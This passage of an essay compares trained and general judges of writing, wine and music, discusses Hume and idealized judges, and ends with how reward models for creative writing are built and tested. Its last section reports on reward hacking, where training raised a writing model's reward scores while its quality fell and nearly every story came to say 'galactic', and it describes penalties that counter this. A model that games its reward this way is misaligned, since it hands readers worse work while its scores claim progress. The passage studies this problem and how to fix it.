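kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Trained readers picked the human excerpt 73% of the time in the first round. Two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree on 61% of pairs. A kappa of 0.41 means the trained readers agreed on about 77%, since (0.77 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.41. General readers agreed on about 55%, compared with the 51% expected by chance.

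The second round is better evidence of what the trained readers had learned. After fine-tuning removed the sound of AI from the prose, they no longer favoured human excerpts, but they agreed with each other more than before, on about 84% of pairs. If they had learned only to reject prose that sounds like AI, they should have agreed less. They mostly liked and rejected the same AI excerpts, so they must have shared some other standard. They could still have picked up that standard together, because they all came from a few similar programs.

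Training doesn't produce this much agreement in every field, as the designers in *TASTE* and Specker and colleagues' art history students showed.

The models in this experiment, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. So the 27% is useful evidence about trained readers but a poor guide to how they would judge a current model's prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a 2026 *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI ones.

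### An AI detector as Hume's key

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran the excerpts through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts, 3% of the fine-tuned ones and none of the human ones. In the first round, the odds that a trained reader would choose an excerpt fell by a factor of about 7.5 as its Pangram score rose from 0 to 1. General readers showed no aversion to high-scoring excerpts, and trained readers no longer showed one in the second round.

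This looks like a modern version of the key in Hume's barrel. The trained readers' verdicts matched independent evidence of a real difference between the excerpts, even though the readers didn't know who had written them.

The match adds less than it seems to, though, because Pangram separated the prompted excerpts from the human ones almost perfectly. Its score was therefore nearly a label for who wrote each excerpt. Dividing the odds by 7.5 is the same as multiplying them by 0.13, the odds ratio in the table. So the detector result mostly repeats the finding that trained readers preferred the human excerpts.

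The general readers chose the AI excerpt 57% of the time, well beyond what chance would produce in so many judgments, so something in the text must have affected them too. The people who laughed at Sancho's kinsmen, by contrast, tasted neither leather nor iron. The general readers' response was weaker than the trained readers' and went the other way. They may have enjoyed the smoothness of the AI prose without noticing its faults, or noticed the same things as the trained readers and liked them.

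The researchers looked for the features behind the trained readers' aversion, and the density of clichés accounted for 16% of the link between that aversion and the detector's score. In the second round the figure was about 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Training could plausibly help people notice clichés, because a phrase is a cliché only in relation to other texts. A reader who meets "a deafening silence" for the first time may find it striking, while one who has met it 200 times knows something about the phrase that the page alone doesn't show. Hume's comparison supplies that knowledge. But clichés and the two other features in the analysis together accounted for only a quarter of the link, so most of what put the trained readers off remains unidentified.

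Even a complete list of those features wouldn't show that they were faults, just as finding the key didn't show that iron spoils wine. People who know that a phrase is worn may still like it, as they like a familiar chorus.

The trained readers may also have recognized the prompted excerpts as AI writing and marked them down for that reason. PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, in which readers gave poems and stories lower ratings if they were told that AI had written them. The trained readers weren't told the source, but anyone familiar with how chatbots write could have recognized it. If recognition explains their verdicts, they did perceive something that the general readers missed, but they disliked the excerpts because of their origin.

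Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by using Hume's method for answering a bad critic. They could mark the clichés in each excerpt, show general readers where the same phrases had appeared before, and ask them to choose again. If many switched to the human excerpt, those readers would have missed something that mattered to them when they first chose. If they saw the clichés and kept their choice, they would differ from the trained readers only in taste. Asking the trained readers to guess each excerpt's author after choosing would show how much of their preference depended on suspecting AI.

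### The reasons readers give

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, analyzed the explanations that the 28 writers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often said an excerpt was "easier to follow" or that it moved them, without explaining how. The writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax, and how these served the meaning of the whole.

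The writers' comments are what we would expect from people who see more in a text. But creative writing programs also teach students to talk this way, and Sibley's man without taste could have learned to as well. The comments are evidence of perception only if they describe the excerpt accurately and help predict the writer's choice.

The researchers also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them they had preferred AI excerpts. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some doubted their expertise. Some began to question their criteria for good writing, or came to think the purpose of writing lies in the writer's process and intentions rather than the quality of the text.

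The excerpts had not changed, so a judge who trusted their own perception might have concluded that the AI had written something good. Changing the standard after learning that an AI has met it is closer to what the preference hypothesis predicts. But the writers had just learned that a machine might take their work, and a person can think, without contradiction, that an excerpt is well written and that writing matters mainly for other reasons.

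In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) give a more systematic account of what each group cares about. They combined five collections of AI and human stories, with 1,471 texts and 101 readers in all, and measured 17 features of each text, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and how much the emotional tone varied. For each reader, they trained a model to predict which of two texts the reader would prefer. They then grouped the readers by the features that helped most with the prediction.

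The readers fell into two groups. Long and complex sentences, varied vocabulary and readability were important to one group, mostly people without literary training. Variety of topics, sentence rhythm and shifts in emotion mattered more to the other, mostly critics and professional writers. Marco and colleagues conclude that the idea of a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

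Their data alone can't support that conclusion, because the two kinds of reader read different texts. In one collection, business students compared film synopses by ordinary people with synopses from a small language model, and preferred the model's 58% of the time. In another, experts compared AI stories with stories from the *New Yorker*, and preferred the AI's 2% of the time. A feature can predict choices in one collection and not in another simply because the texts in the second hardly differ in that feature. If the business students had read the *New Yorker* stories, their choices might have been much more like the experts'. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoided this problem by giving both kinds of reader the same pairs of texts.

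### General readers on their own

Other studies have tested mostly general readers. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery used poems by ten poets, including Chaucer, Shakespeare, Emily Dickinson and Sylvia Plath, and imitations by ChatGPT 3.5, an early version of the chatbot. Their 1,634 participants correctly identified whether a human or AI wrote a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group rated the AI poems higher overall. Porter and Machery suggest that the imitations were easier to understand, and that people mistook the difficulty of the human poems for AI incoherence.

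That explanation fits the perception hypothesis well. A reader with more experience of Dickinson might recognize a difficult line as compressed rather than a blunder. But most participants rarely read poetry, and the study had no group of trained readers to test whether experience makes this difference.

Sears and Weisberg (2026), in *Bot or not*, found a similar preference for AI in prose. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories. The researchers told some readers truthfully whether a person or ChatGPT had written the story, and misled the others. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that readers rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% more engaging, and rated a story about 3% higher if they thought a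 person had written it.

In two further experiments, 905 people read both kinds of story and tried to tell which was which. They were right 39% of the time in one and 52% in the other, no better than guessing. People did better if they said they knew a lot about AI, but not if they said they knew a lot about fiction.

This may not count against the idea that literary experience sharpens perception, because calling oneself knowledgeable about fiction is not the same as spending two years in a writing program, and guessing who wrote a story is a different task from judging it. Farrell (2026) reports in *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* that when 69 professional translators tried to identify AI stories, nearly as many reversed the labels as got them right. A translator who reversed the labels may have noticed the same difference as one who got them right, but drawn the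 wrong conclusion from it.

Six stories are also too few to show what readers think of AI fiction in general. More readers would give a more precise estimate of how much people like those six, but six other stories could give a different result. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a popular test with the same weakness, run by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence. Readers were given eight stories of about 350 words, some by award-winning authors. They couldn't reliably identify the AI stories and preferred them.

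Appel, Malecki and colleagues used many more stories, 100 by students and 100 by ChatGPT, and their results were less favorable to AI. They randomly assigned 380 people, who had no reason to suspect that AI was involved, to read one story each. Readers found the two kinds of story equally novel and entertaining but felt less absorbed in the world of the AI stories. A statistical analysis linked this difference to ChatGPT's sparing use of personal pronouns such as "she" and "my". Hardly anyone counts pronouns while reading, so if the analysis is right, untrained readers can respond to a feature of a text without noticing it. Training might then mainly help them identify what they were already responding to.

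### Wine and music judges

Judges of wine and music are easier to test for consistency, because an organizer can serve the same wine twice and competitions record the order in which musicians perform.

Robert Hodgson, a Californian winemaker, tested 65 to 70 judges a year for four years at a large American wine competition and reported the results in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). Each panel of four tasted 30 wines, and three of the glasses came from the same bottle. Only about 10% of the judges consistently put the three identical glasses in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave one of these glasses a bronze medal and another a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

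A later study by Hodgson covered 13 competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won a gold medal in at least one, but 84% of those gold-medal wines won nothing in another.

These results count against the perception hypothesis, but they don't support the preference hypothesis either, because a judge who has absorbed the tastes of the wine trade should apply them to the third glass as well as the first. The results show that chance greatly affects verdicts when someone tastes 30 wines in a row. In the terms of the beholder index, most of these judges' variation was unrepeatable error rather than shared or private taste.

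Training does seem to make some difference when tasters don't know a wine's price. Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) analyzed more than 6,000 blind tastings in *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* People without wine training liked expensive wines slightly less than cheap ones, while those with training tended to like them more. So training helps people respond to something that correlates with price. That could be quality, but producers also charge more for wines that experts are known to like, and someone who had learned the experts' preferences would show the same pattern.

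The economists Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels in *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (2003). Twelve finalists play in an order drawn by lot, two each evening. The order has nothing to do with talent, so it shouldn't affect the ranking if the jury judges only how well they play. But pianists who played later in the week or second in an evening tended to rank higher.

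One likely reason is that every finalist has to play a new concerto written for the competition. The jurors hardly know it on the first evening and have heard it many times by the last. Hume would have expected this to matter, since he thought our first encounter with a work is hurried and confused. If this explanation is right, expert musicians do perceive more as they become familiar with a piece, but the pianists who play early are at a disadvantage because the jurors are still learning the concerto.

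Ginsburgh and van Ours also used the random draw for playing order to test whether a high ranking helps a pianist's career. Pianists who ranked higher went on to make more recordings and get better ratings from critics, and this was true even of the part of their ranking that came from a lucky draw. The day a pianist plays doesn't affect their talent, so the ranking itself must have influenced the critics and record companies. This is clear evidence for the preference hypothesis, because people whose job is to judge music were following status.

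### Seeing the same paintings again

If training works mostly by making things familiar, we should be able to produce some of its effects just by showing people things repeatedly. The psychologist James Cutting tried this in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure* (2003). Psychologists had known for decades that people come to like many things better after seeing them often, even if they don't remember seeing them. Cutting suspected that this effect helps famous paintings stay famous.

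The painter Caillebotte left his collection of his friends' work to the French state. Cutting argued that the collection had shaped the Impressionist canon because museums display its paintings, books reproduce them, and people grow fond of what they see. He found that students preferred the paintings that appeared most often in books. During a lecture course, he showed another class less famous Impressionist paintings for about two seconds at a time, about four times as often as famous ones. By the end, that class no longer preferred the famous paintings.

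Cutting's result is a problem for anyone who treats a canon as a record of what good judges have perceived. The students hadn't studied the paintings, and two seconds is barely enough to see what a picture shows. But all of the paintings were by accomplished artists, and viewers will like a good painting better after repeated viewings whether they find more to enjoy each time or merely get used to it.

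Aaron Meskin, Mark Phelan and colleagues (2013) therefore repeated the experiment with paintings they considered bad. In *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, they showed students landscapes by Thomas Kinkade, Windsor's example of a popular painter whom critics dislike, and comparison paintings by the Victorian artist John Everett Millais. If exposure alone increases liking, the students should have come to like both painters more. But the more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it, while their liking for the Millais paintings did not fall.

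The students had no critic telling them what to think and no group to impress, so the preference hypothesis does not easily explain why they came to like Kinkade's paintings less. Hume predicted a similar decline when he said that showy work pleases at first but soon becomes tiresome. But the experiment compares only two painters, and Kinkade's glowing cottages look much alike, so the students may have got bored with them without noticing anything wrong. Repeating the experiment with many painters, and with bad paintings as varied as the good ones, would show whether quality or monotony caused the decline.

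### What the evidence supports

Training can both help a person perceive more and change what they like. An MFA student may learn to notice when a phrase is overused, which is a matter of perception, and learn from the same teacher that serious writers never use such phrases, which may be only a local custom. Studies that measure only judges' verdicts can't distinguish these two effects.

There is fairly good evidence that training readers of prose does more than teach them loyalties. Trained readers agreed with one another without knowing who had written the texts, and they kept agreeing when their shared standard led them to choose a machine's work over their colleagues'. Readers who were merely defending their group would have chosen the machine's work only if they mistook it for a colleague's. But nobody has yet shown that the features trained readers respond to are faults or merits by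 any standard except their own.

A wine judge's title or years of experience are poor evidence that the judge can even repeat a verdict. The readers had an easier task because they could compare two short texts side by side for as long as they wanted, so the gap between the two fields may come as much from the conditions as from the judges. Developers who hire experts should copy the readers' conditions and, as Hodgson did with wine, have the experts judge some items more than once. One good result isn't enough to identify a reliable judge, because the judges who were consistent in one year of Hodgson's study did no better than average in other years.

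Trained readers also agree with each other more. If we treat kappa on the prompted excerpts as the correlation between two readers, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the average of three trained readers is about as reliable as the average of 24 general readers. But trained readers preferred the human excerpts and general readers preferred the AI ones, so the two averages would reliably disagree. A developer who chooses trained readers because they agree more gets a good measurement of their taste, but still needs a reason to think that general readers would come to share that taste if they could see what trained readers see.

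## Whether ideal judges would agree, and whether that would be good

If general readers learned to see everything that trained readers see, they might still prefer different stories. Near the end of his essay, Hume concedes that people with nothing wrong with their taste would still differ for two reasons. One is age and temperament. A reader's favourite author may be the love poet Ovid at twenty, the reflective Horace at forty and the historian Tacitus at fifty. Some readers like concise writing and others like it rich, and some will forgive twenty absurdities for one moving line. Hume says we choose our favourite authors as we choose our friends, and that no standard can settle such preferences.

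The other kind comes from the customs of an age or country. Hume's contemporaries found it hard to warm to princesses who fetch water from the spring and kings who cook their own dinner. French and English audiences didn't enjoy Terence's *Andria*, a Roman comedy whose heroine never appears on stage. A learned reader can make allowances for such customs, but Hume thinks most audiences can't.

Hume doesn't extend this tolerance to morals. He counts it as a real fault when a poet, even Homer, describes cruelty without condemning it. He also thinks bigotry disfigures Racine's *Athalie*, a fine play in which a high priest warns that the earth may open and burn a priest of Baal. But Parisians applauded the play, and a Parisian critic with all five of the qualities Hume requires might have admired the scene. So what counts as a blameless difference depends partly on whose morals are right.

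Hume says blameless differences affect how much people praise a work but don't erase the boundary between good and bad. Two true judges could therefore agree that Ovid and Tacitus are both excellent. But if one scores Ovid 9 and Tacitus 8, and the other does the reverse, they will give opposite answers when a developer asks which is better. Developers who ask judges to compare texts of similar quality are asking the kind of question on which Hume most expects true judges to differ.

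### Whether perfect judges could differ

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Shelley and Timothy Costelloe think Hume's true judges are perfect evaluators who never disagree. Paul Guyer, Galgut and others dispute this, and Mothersill and Savile emphasize the passages in which even the best critics differ.

The case for agreement starts from Hume's claim that the principles of taste are the same in everyone. When people's verdicts differ, he says, we can commonly find a defect in somebody. Judges without defects would then seem to have only the shared principles to judge by. But "commonly" allows for exceptions, and Hume himself says that a reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. Neither age is a defect. A judge with no leaning towards either writer would have to be a person of no particular age or temperament. Shelley could reply that an ideal judge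 needn't be a possible person, just as a perfect circle needn't be a possible drawing. But Hume's evidence for a standard is that real readers went on enjoying Homer, and we can infer little from that about what an ageless reader would enjoy.

The philosopher Alan Goldman accepts in *Aesthetic Value* (1995) that ideal judges can have disagreements they cannot resolve, and concludes that a work's value is relative to judges who share a sensibility. Ana is right to call a poem moving if ideal judges with her sensibility would find it moving. Ben can also be right to deny that the same poem is moving, if ideal judges who share his sensibility would not find it so. Either can still be wrong because they read carelessly or know too few poems.

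A developer could apply this idea to the model that predicts a user's taste from a few shared scorers. The scorers would be learned from comparisons made by well-practised judges instead of by everybody, and only the weights would come from Ana. The system would then estimate what judges with tastes like hers would admire.

The difficulty is deciding how similar a judge must be to Ana. If we group people broadly, the judges in her group will still disagree, but if we keep narrowing the group, she will eventually be its only member and her standard will be an idealized version of herself. Practice may also change the judges' sensibilities, so that nobody who has read enough poetry to qualify as a judge still shares hers.

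### Ideal versions of one person

Philosophers have studied idealized selves mostly to explain what is good for a person. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) starts with the simplest theory, that something is good for us if we want it. This fails when someone wants a drug without knowing its long-term effects. On a better theory, something is good for us if we would want it with full information, including experience of all the lives open to us. But a labourer's fully informed self might have learned to love proving theorems, and that doesn't make a difficult theorem good for the labourer. Peter Railton therefore asks what our fully informed self would want us to want, given our actual situation.

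On Railton's version, a fully informed Ana might love a difficult poem and still recommend an easier one to Ana as she is. Shemmer objects that the theory doesn't specify how the informed adviser should adjust her recommendations to suit the actual person. If the adviser doesn't recommend an expensive wine because the actual person wouldn't enjoy it enough, the theory relies on an idea of pleasure or well-being that it was supposed to explain.

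The philosopher David Enoch questions why anyone should idealize at all, in an argument quoted in a reader's comment on Gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about these theories. We keep a watch's battery charged because we want the watch to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, even with a flat battery. Similarly, if people's responses make a poem good, it is unclear why only careful and experienced people's responses should count.

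The detective reading of Hume avoids this objection, because on that reading good judges are more accurate instruments. The constitutive reading needs another defence, which might draw on an example in Sobel (2009), *Subjectivism and Idealization*, about a person who would love pineapple if they tried it. Someone who has never tasted pineapple isn't yet responding to its taste, just as Ben wasn't fully responding to the poem when he read it on a noisy train. This is a good reason to have Ben read the poem again, but a weaker reason to make him read 200 other poems first.

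Full information may also be impossible. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Connie Rosati argue that an adviser can't compare all the lives open to a person, because no single viewpoint can contain all the experiences involved. In a review of Rosati's paper, Norlin (1995) contrasts this with choosing ice cream. Liquorice and peach are easy to compare because choosing one over the other doesn't change a person's tastes. But someone choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so "chameleon-like" that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference.

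The adviser could try the experiences one at a time, but their order would matter. A reader can read a mystery first without knowing who the murderer is and then reread it knowing, but can't do this the other way round. Sobel also considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next. Every experience is then new, but somebody still has to combine the verdicts, and the person who enjoyed the surprise and the one who enjoyed spotting the clues may have judged by different standards.

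Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that her arguments don't affect theories that require only as much information as a person can take in. Gwern adds that Sobel assumes the adviser must never make a mistake. These replies work well for taste, since Hume's judges are experienced people who have read a great deal but not everything. But if a judge's experience is limited, somebody has to choose which experiences the judge should have and in what order.

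### Jazz first or opera first

Idealization matters in AI because a system that did exactly what people now want would also act on their mistakes. In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would act where these idealized wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

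In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) doubts that idealization leads to a single answer. He imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. This self shows him its ideal world, where light bounces between tiny mirrors in patterns he can't understand, and compares the appeal to that of abstract jazz. He can't tell whether this self has found something precious or lost touch with everything he cares about. Its approval of its own values doesn't settle this, because brainwashed people can also approve of the values they end up with.

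Carlsmith also worries that two people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values. A simple model shows how this could happen with music. A listener's liking for jazz is a number between 0 and 1, and her liking for opera is 1 minus that number. Each year she studies one kind of music, and her liking for it moves towards 1 by a fraction of the remaining distance equal to her current liking. If she starts at 0.5 and studies jazz, her liking for jazz rises halfway to 1, reaching 0.75. Her liking for opera is now only 0.25, so a year of opera moves her liking for jazz a quarter of the way back towards 0, to about 0.56. If she studies opera first and then jazz, her liking for jazz ends at about 0.44.

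The gap grows if she keeps alternating:

| Years of each | Liking for jazz, jazz first | Liking for jazz, opera first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

If she started with jazz, she loves jazz after five years of each, even though she has just spent a year on opera. Her small early preference for jazz made every later year of jazz more effective and every year of opera less effective.

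This depends on the learning rule. If her taste were the average of everything she had studied, the order wouldn't matter, and she would end at 0.5 either way. The model also assumes that liking jazz more means liking opera less, which isn't true of many people. Researchers could test real listeners by randomly choosing which music they study first and comparing their tastes several years later.

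If real people are at all like this, the jazz lover and the opera lover have equal claims to be the ideal version of the same listener. Telling each about the other wouldn't settle which one is ideal, because the jazz lover can't hear what the opera lover hears just by knowing that she could have come to love opera. Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their idealized selves as possible advisers and decide for themselves which to follow. In his view, such decisions partly create a person's values. But a developer who chooses the order in which a system introduces people to music makes much of that decision for them.

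### What to do with several answers

A set of conflicting ideals can still rule things out. Carlsmith points out that none of his plausible idealized selves wants to spend his resources eating bricks, whatever else they disagree about. Suppose two idealized listeners with less extreme tastes than those in the model score four recordings out of 10:

| Recording | Jazz first | Opera first |
|---|---|---|
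| Jazz set | 9 | 6 |
| Opera aria | 6 | 9 |
| The same aria, sung flat | 2 | 3 |
| Lift music | 1 | 1 |

The two judges agree on five of the six comparisons. Both prefer the top two recordings, the jazz set and the aria, to the flat aria, and the flat aria to lift music. They disagree only about whether the jazz set is better than the aria. A system could learn the five shared rankings and leave the choice between the top two to the user.

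An ordinary reward model can't leave open whether the jazz set or the aria is better, because it gives each recording a single score. Giving them the same score doesn't leave the question open either. Suppose the band records a slightly better version of its set, which the jazz-first listener scores 9.5 and the opera-first listener 6.5. Both prefer it to the original set, so it should get a higher score. But if the original tied with the aria, the new version must beat the aria, even though the opera-first listener still thinks the aria is much better. The system therefore needs a separate score for each idealized listener, and should rank one recording above another only when every listener does.

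Requiring unanimity becomes a problem when there are many judges. If each of ten judges has an independent 95% chance of ranking a pair the usual way, all ten will do so only about 60% of the time. One eccentric judge can prevent a verdict on almost every pair. Developers could require agreement from nine out of ten instead, but the result would depend on which judges they included. They would need a reason to exclude a judge whose taste came from brainwashing while keeping one who had spent a year listening only to opera.

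### Becoming like everyone else

Even if all ideal judges agreed, people might not want to become like them. Levinson thinks our preferences in art partly make us who we are, and calls a person's whole set of preferences their *aesthetic personality*. If ideal judges share all their preferences, people become less distinctive as they approach the ideal. The philosopher Alexander Nehamas calls a world in which everyone likes the same things "desolate" and "desperate".

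Levinson tries to show that ideal judges with the same preferences could still have distinct personalities. They would have reached those preferences by different routes. For example, one may have grown up on ballads and another on Bach. Riggle replies that a person's history may cause their preferences but isn't itself a preference, so by Levinson's definition it isn't part of their aesthetic personality.

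Levinson puts more weight on the choices ideal judges could make between equally good works. Two judges might agree that Warhol and Motherwell are equally good painters, but one might spend the afternoon looking at Warhol and the other at Motherwell. Riggle doubts that this difference reflects their personalities, since they might swap tomorrow. Levinson would need preferences that are part of a judge's personality but don't affect the shared verdict. Hume's blameless differences might supply them, if Levinson let an aesthetic personality include how strongly a judge likes each work. Two judges could then agree that Ovid is excellent even if only one likes him enough to read him on holiday.

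Levinson also suggests that judges who love the same sonata will experience it differently, because they bring different memories to it. Riggle objects that Levinson defined an aesthetic personality by preferences, not experiences. Even on a broader definition, people who agree about great works in every art and genre probably like them for similar reasons. If their experiences differed greatly while all their preferences matched, nobody could tell.

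Riggle also asks why uniqueness should matter. For all he knows, every city has somebody with nearly the same taste as his, and that doesn't bother him. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to learn to appreciate Schubert's piano sonatas or Brahms's. She hears that the only other person with her taste has chosen Schubert, so choosing Brahms would make her taste unique. Riggle can't see how that gives her a good reason to choose Brahms.

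He also thinks Nehamas's nightmare is ambiguous. A world in which people only pretended to love the same things would be bad. But if they really loved them, Riggle would like every room and every song, and it is harder to see what would be wrong. Even if uniqueness matters for some other reason, that wouldn't show that the ideal judge is the wrong *aesthetic* ideal. Similarly, someone might be happier with a false belief, but believing only truths could still be the ideal for belief.

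Riggle worries more about attachments like Oliver's to Radiohead. An ideal judge who understood everything of value by loving it would have to love both Hemingway and death metal, which is hard to imagine one person doing. Marty Friedman, a former guitarist in the metal band Megadeth, became so passionate about Japanese pop that he learned Japanese and moved to Japan, but he lost interest in heavy metal. Riggle allows that a judge without such attachments might be a good standard for settling disputes about artistic merit, even if becoming like that judge is a poor way to live. So a developer could use an ideal judge's verdicts to reject bad drafts without trying to make users share the judge's taste.

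### One ideal for everyone

Riggle asks what difference it makes whether two people share a taste or two thousand do. It may make no difference to any of them. But if millions of people get their recommendations and lessons from one system trained on one ideal, the lack of variety can do harm even if nobody cares about being unique.

Levinson's replies also become weaker in that case. People now discover music in different orders because, for example, one has a father who plays jazz and another has a friend with a spare opera ticket. If a single system starts everyone on jazz, the model listeners all end up at 0.98, and none of them loves opera. If it also points out the same details to everyone, their experiences of each piece will probably become more alike.

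Readers can also lose the freedom to choose between equally good works without anyone's taste changing. Suppose a million people ask for a novel, and 20 novels are equally good. If a reward model gives one of them 8.01 and the others 8.00, a system that always recommends the highest score will send all million readers to the same book. Choosing at random among novels with nearly equal scores would send about 50,000 readers to each, and would barely lower the quality of what they read even if the 0.01 difference is real.

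Random choice doesn't help if the ideal is wrong. When critics neglected Caravaggio, Longhi could still come to a different view and persuade others. If one system that undervalued Caravaggio had taught all critics how to look at paintings, a critic like Longhi would have been less likely to appear. New kinds of art would face the same problem, since a poet who invents a form needs some early readers whose taste differs from the prevailing standard.

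A shared system would also weaken the evidence that its ideal was correct, because readers would no longer judge independently. If everyone learned to read from the same system, a million readers who agreed with its verdict on a new epic would provide little more evidence than the system's verdict alone.

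## What models learn when trained on taste

A system can spread one taste to millions of people only if its reward model has learned a taste, and many reward models may not have. On the text pairs in *Beyond Correctness*, a benchmark also called WritingPreferenceBench, standard reward models did barely better than chance.

### Whether reward models pick up taste

Their score of 52.7% is an average over four reward models, each tested in English and Chinese. The researchers also tested three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing. The best of these got 81.8% of the English pairs right, which the paper's summary presents as the accuracy of reasoning reward models in general. But that model got 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two got between 50.3% and 62.6%. The three average about 65% across both languages.

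Reasoning can't be the whole explanation for the best result. The researchers gave the same pairs to 14 general-purpose language models, and those that reasoned at length did no better than the rest. OpenAI's o3 got 48.1% of the English pairs right, while ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, which isn't a reasoning model, got 68.7%. (These models date from 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.)

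The low average for standard reward models is also less damning than it looks, because it mostly shows that reward models made for other purposes are bad at judging writing. One of the four, which Nvidia built to score mathematics, had little chance to learn about poetry. Another got 62.6% of the 1,200 English pairs right, which it would almost never do by guessing. Two of the four have identical English scores in every genre, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

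Developers get better results by training reward models on stories. The best standard reward models trained on LitBench's pairs predict Reddit votes about 78% of the time, and Wei and colleagues report 80.7% for their model, which reasons before judging. Reasoning made more difference when Li and colleagues tested models against screenwriters' choices. Their reasoning model matched 68.3% of those choices, compared with 54.1% for a standard reward model of the same size.

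All of these figures depend on which pairs the researchers kept. WritingPreferenceBench's rule that two of three annotators must agree is easy to meet, since three people scoring at random from 0 to 3 would meet it for 63% of pairs. But its rule that the scores must differ by at least a point removes the close calls. The two texts in a typical pair scored 3 and 2 in English, and 3 and 1 in Chinese. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can recognize a difference that most of a small panel found clear. Only four annotators worked on the English texts. The benchmark also leaves out many of the pairs that judges disagree on, where it matters most whose taste a model has learned.

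The researchers also report that scores vary widely between genres. For Chinese poetry, one standard reward model scored 18.2% and another 81.8%. But nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, so these two probably represent 2 and 9 right answers out of 11. With so few pairs, even a model that guessed at random would often score 15 points above or below 50%.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) gave model judges the much easier test of distinguishing a story from the same words in random order. It tested two families of small open models at each stage of training. Every version passed when asked which text was better, but only the untrained base models passed when asked which was more creative. One trained version chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Larger models may not have this problem, but the test takes little effort, and developers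 who use a model to reward creativity would be wise to run it first.

An accurate reward model can also learn things that developers didn't mean to teach. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) presents evidence that image reward models trained on people's comparisons give higher scores to attractive faces, apparently because the raters favoured them. The effect was weaker in a reward model whose rating instructions put less emphasis on personal taste. This is an error if the reward model is meant to judge how good a picture is, since a fine portrait of a plain face shouldn't lose points, but not if it is meant to predict what people like to look at. *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises a similar worry about text reward models, which may favour the recognizable style of the models whose answers they were trained on.

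### What happens as training goes on

A reward model that ranks most pairs correctly can still be bad to train on, because training makes whatever scores highest more common, including outputs the reward model overrates. Suppose a reward model scores stories perfectly, except that it adds ten points to any story containing a certain trick. If 1 draft in 100 contains the trick, only about 2% of random pairs will include it, so the reward model would still do extremely well on a benchmark of such pairs.

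Over-optimization can happen when training makes a writing model's highest-scoring drafts more likely. Suppose the model produces 16 drafts for each prompt, and about 15% of these groups contain the trick. A draft with the trick scores highest in each of those groups, so training makes the trick more common. Once 20% of drafts contain it, 97% of groups do. When every draft contains it, they all gain the same ten points, so comparing them gives no signal for removing it.

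Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They used a LitBench reward model, which had learned from Reddit votes, to train a larger model on 12,414 story prompts. The reward model's scores kept rising over 200 training steps, but the larger model's score on a separate creative writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

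The benchmark also uses a language model as its judge, so the falling score alone doesn't prove that people would have liked the stories less. But a model that keeps putting "galactic" in its stories has an obvious flaw, whatever its score. The word does no harm in a single story, and a reward model that scores one story at a time can't penalize the repetition.

To fix this, Baldo and colleagues added penalties during training. Every five steps, a second language model read a sample of new stories with their scores, looked for bad habits that seemed to be earning reward, and described one as a new penalty. A third model checked each story against the current list, and each penalty that applied lowered the story's score by half a point. With this method the benchmark score peaked at 62.1 and ended at 60.5. Retraining the reward model on the habits they had discovered did not prevent the problem.

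In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied over-optimization across many model sizes. To detect it, they needed a stand-in for the target, so they trained a large language model on 21,000 of LitBench's pairs and called it the "gold" judge. Its choices matched the Reddit votes on 79% of 1,000 pairs that weren't in its training data.

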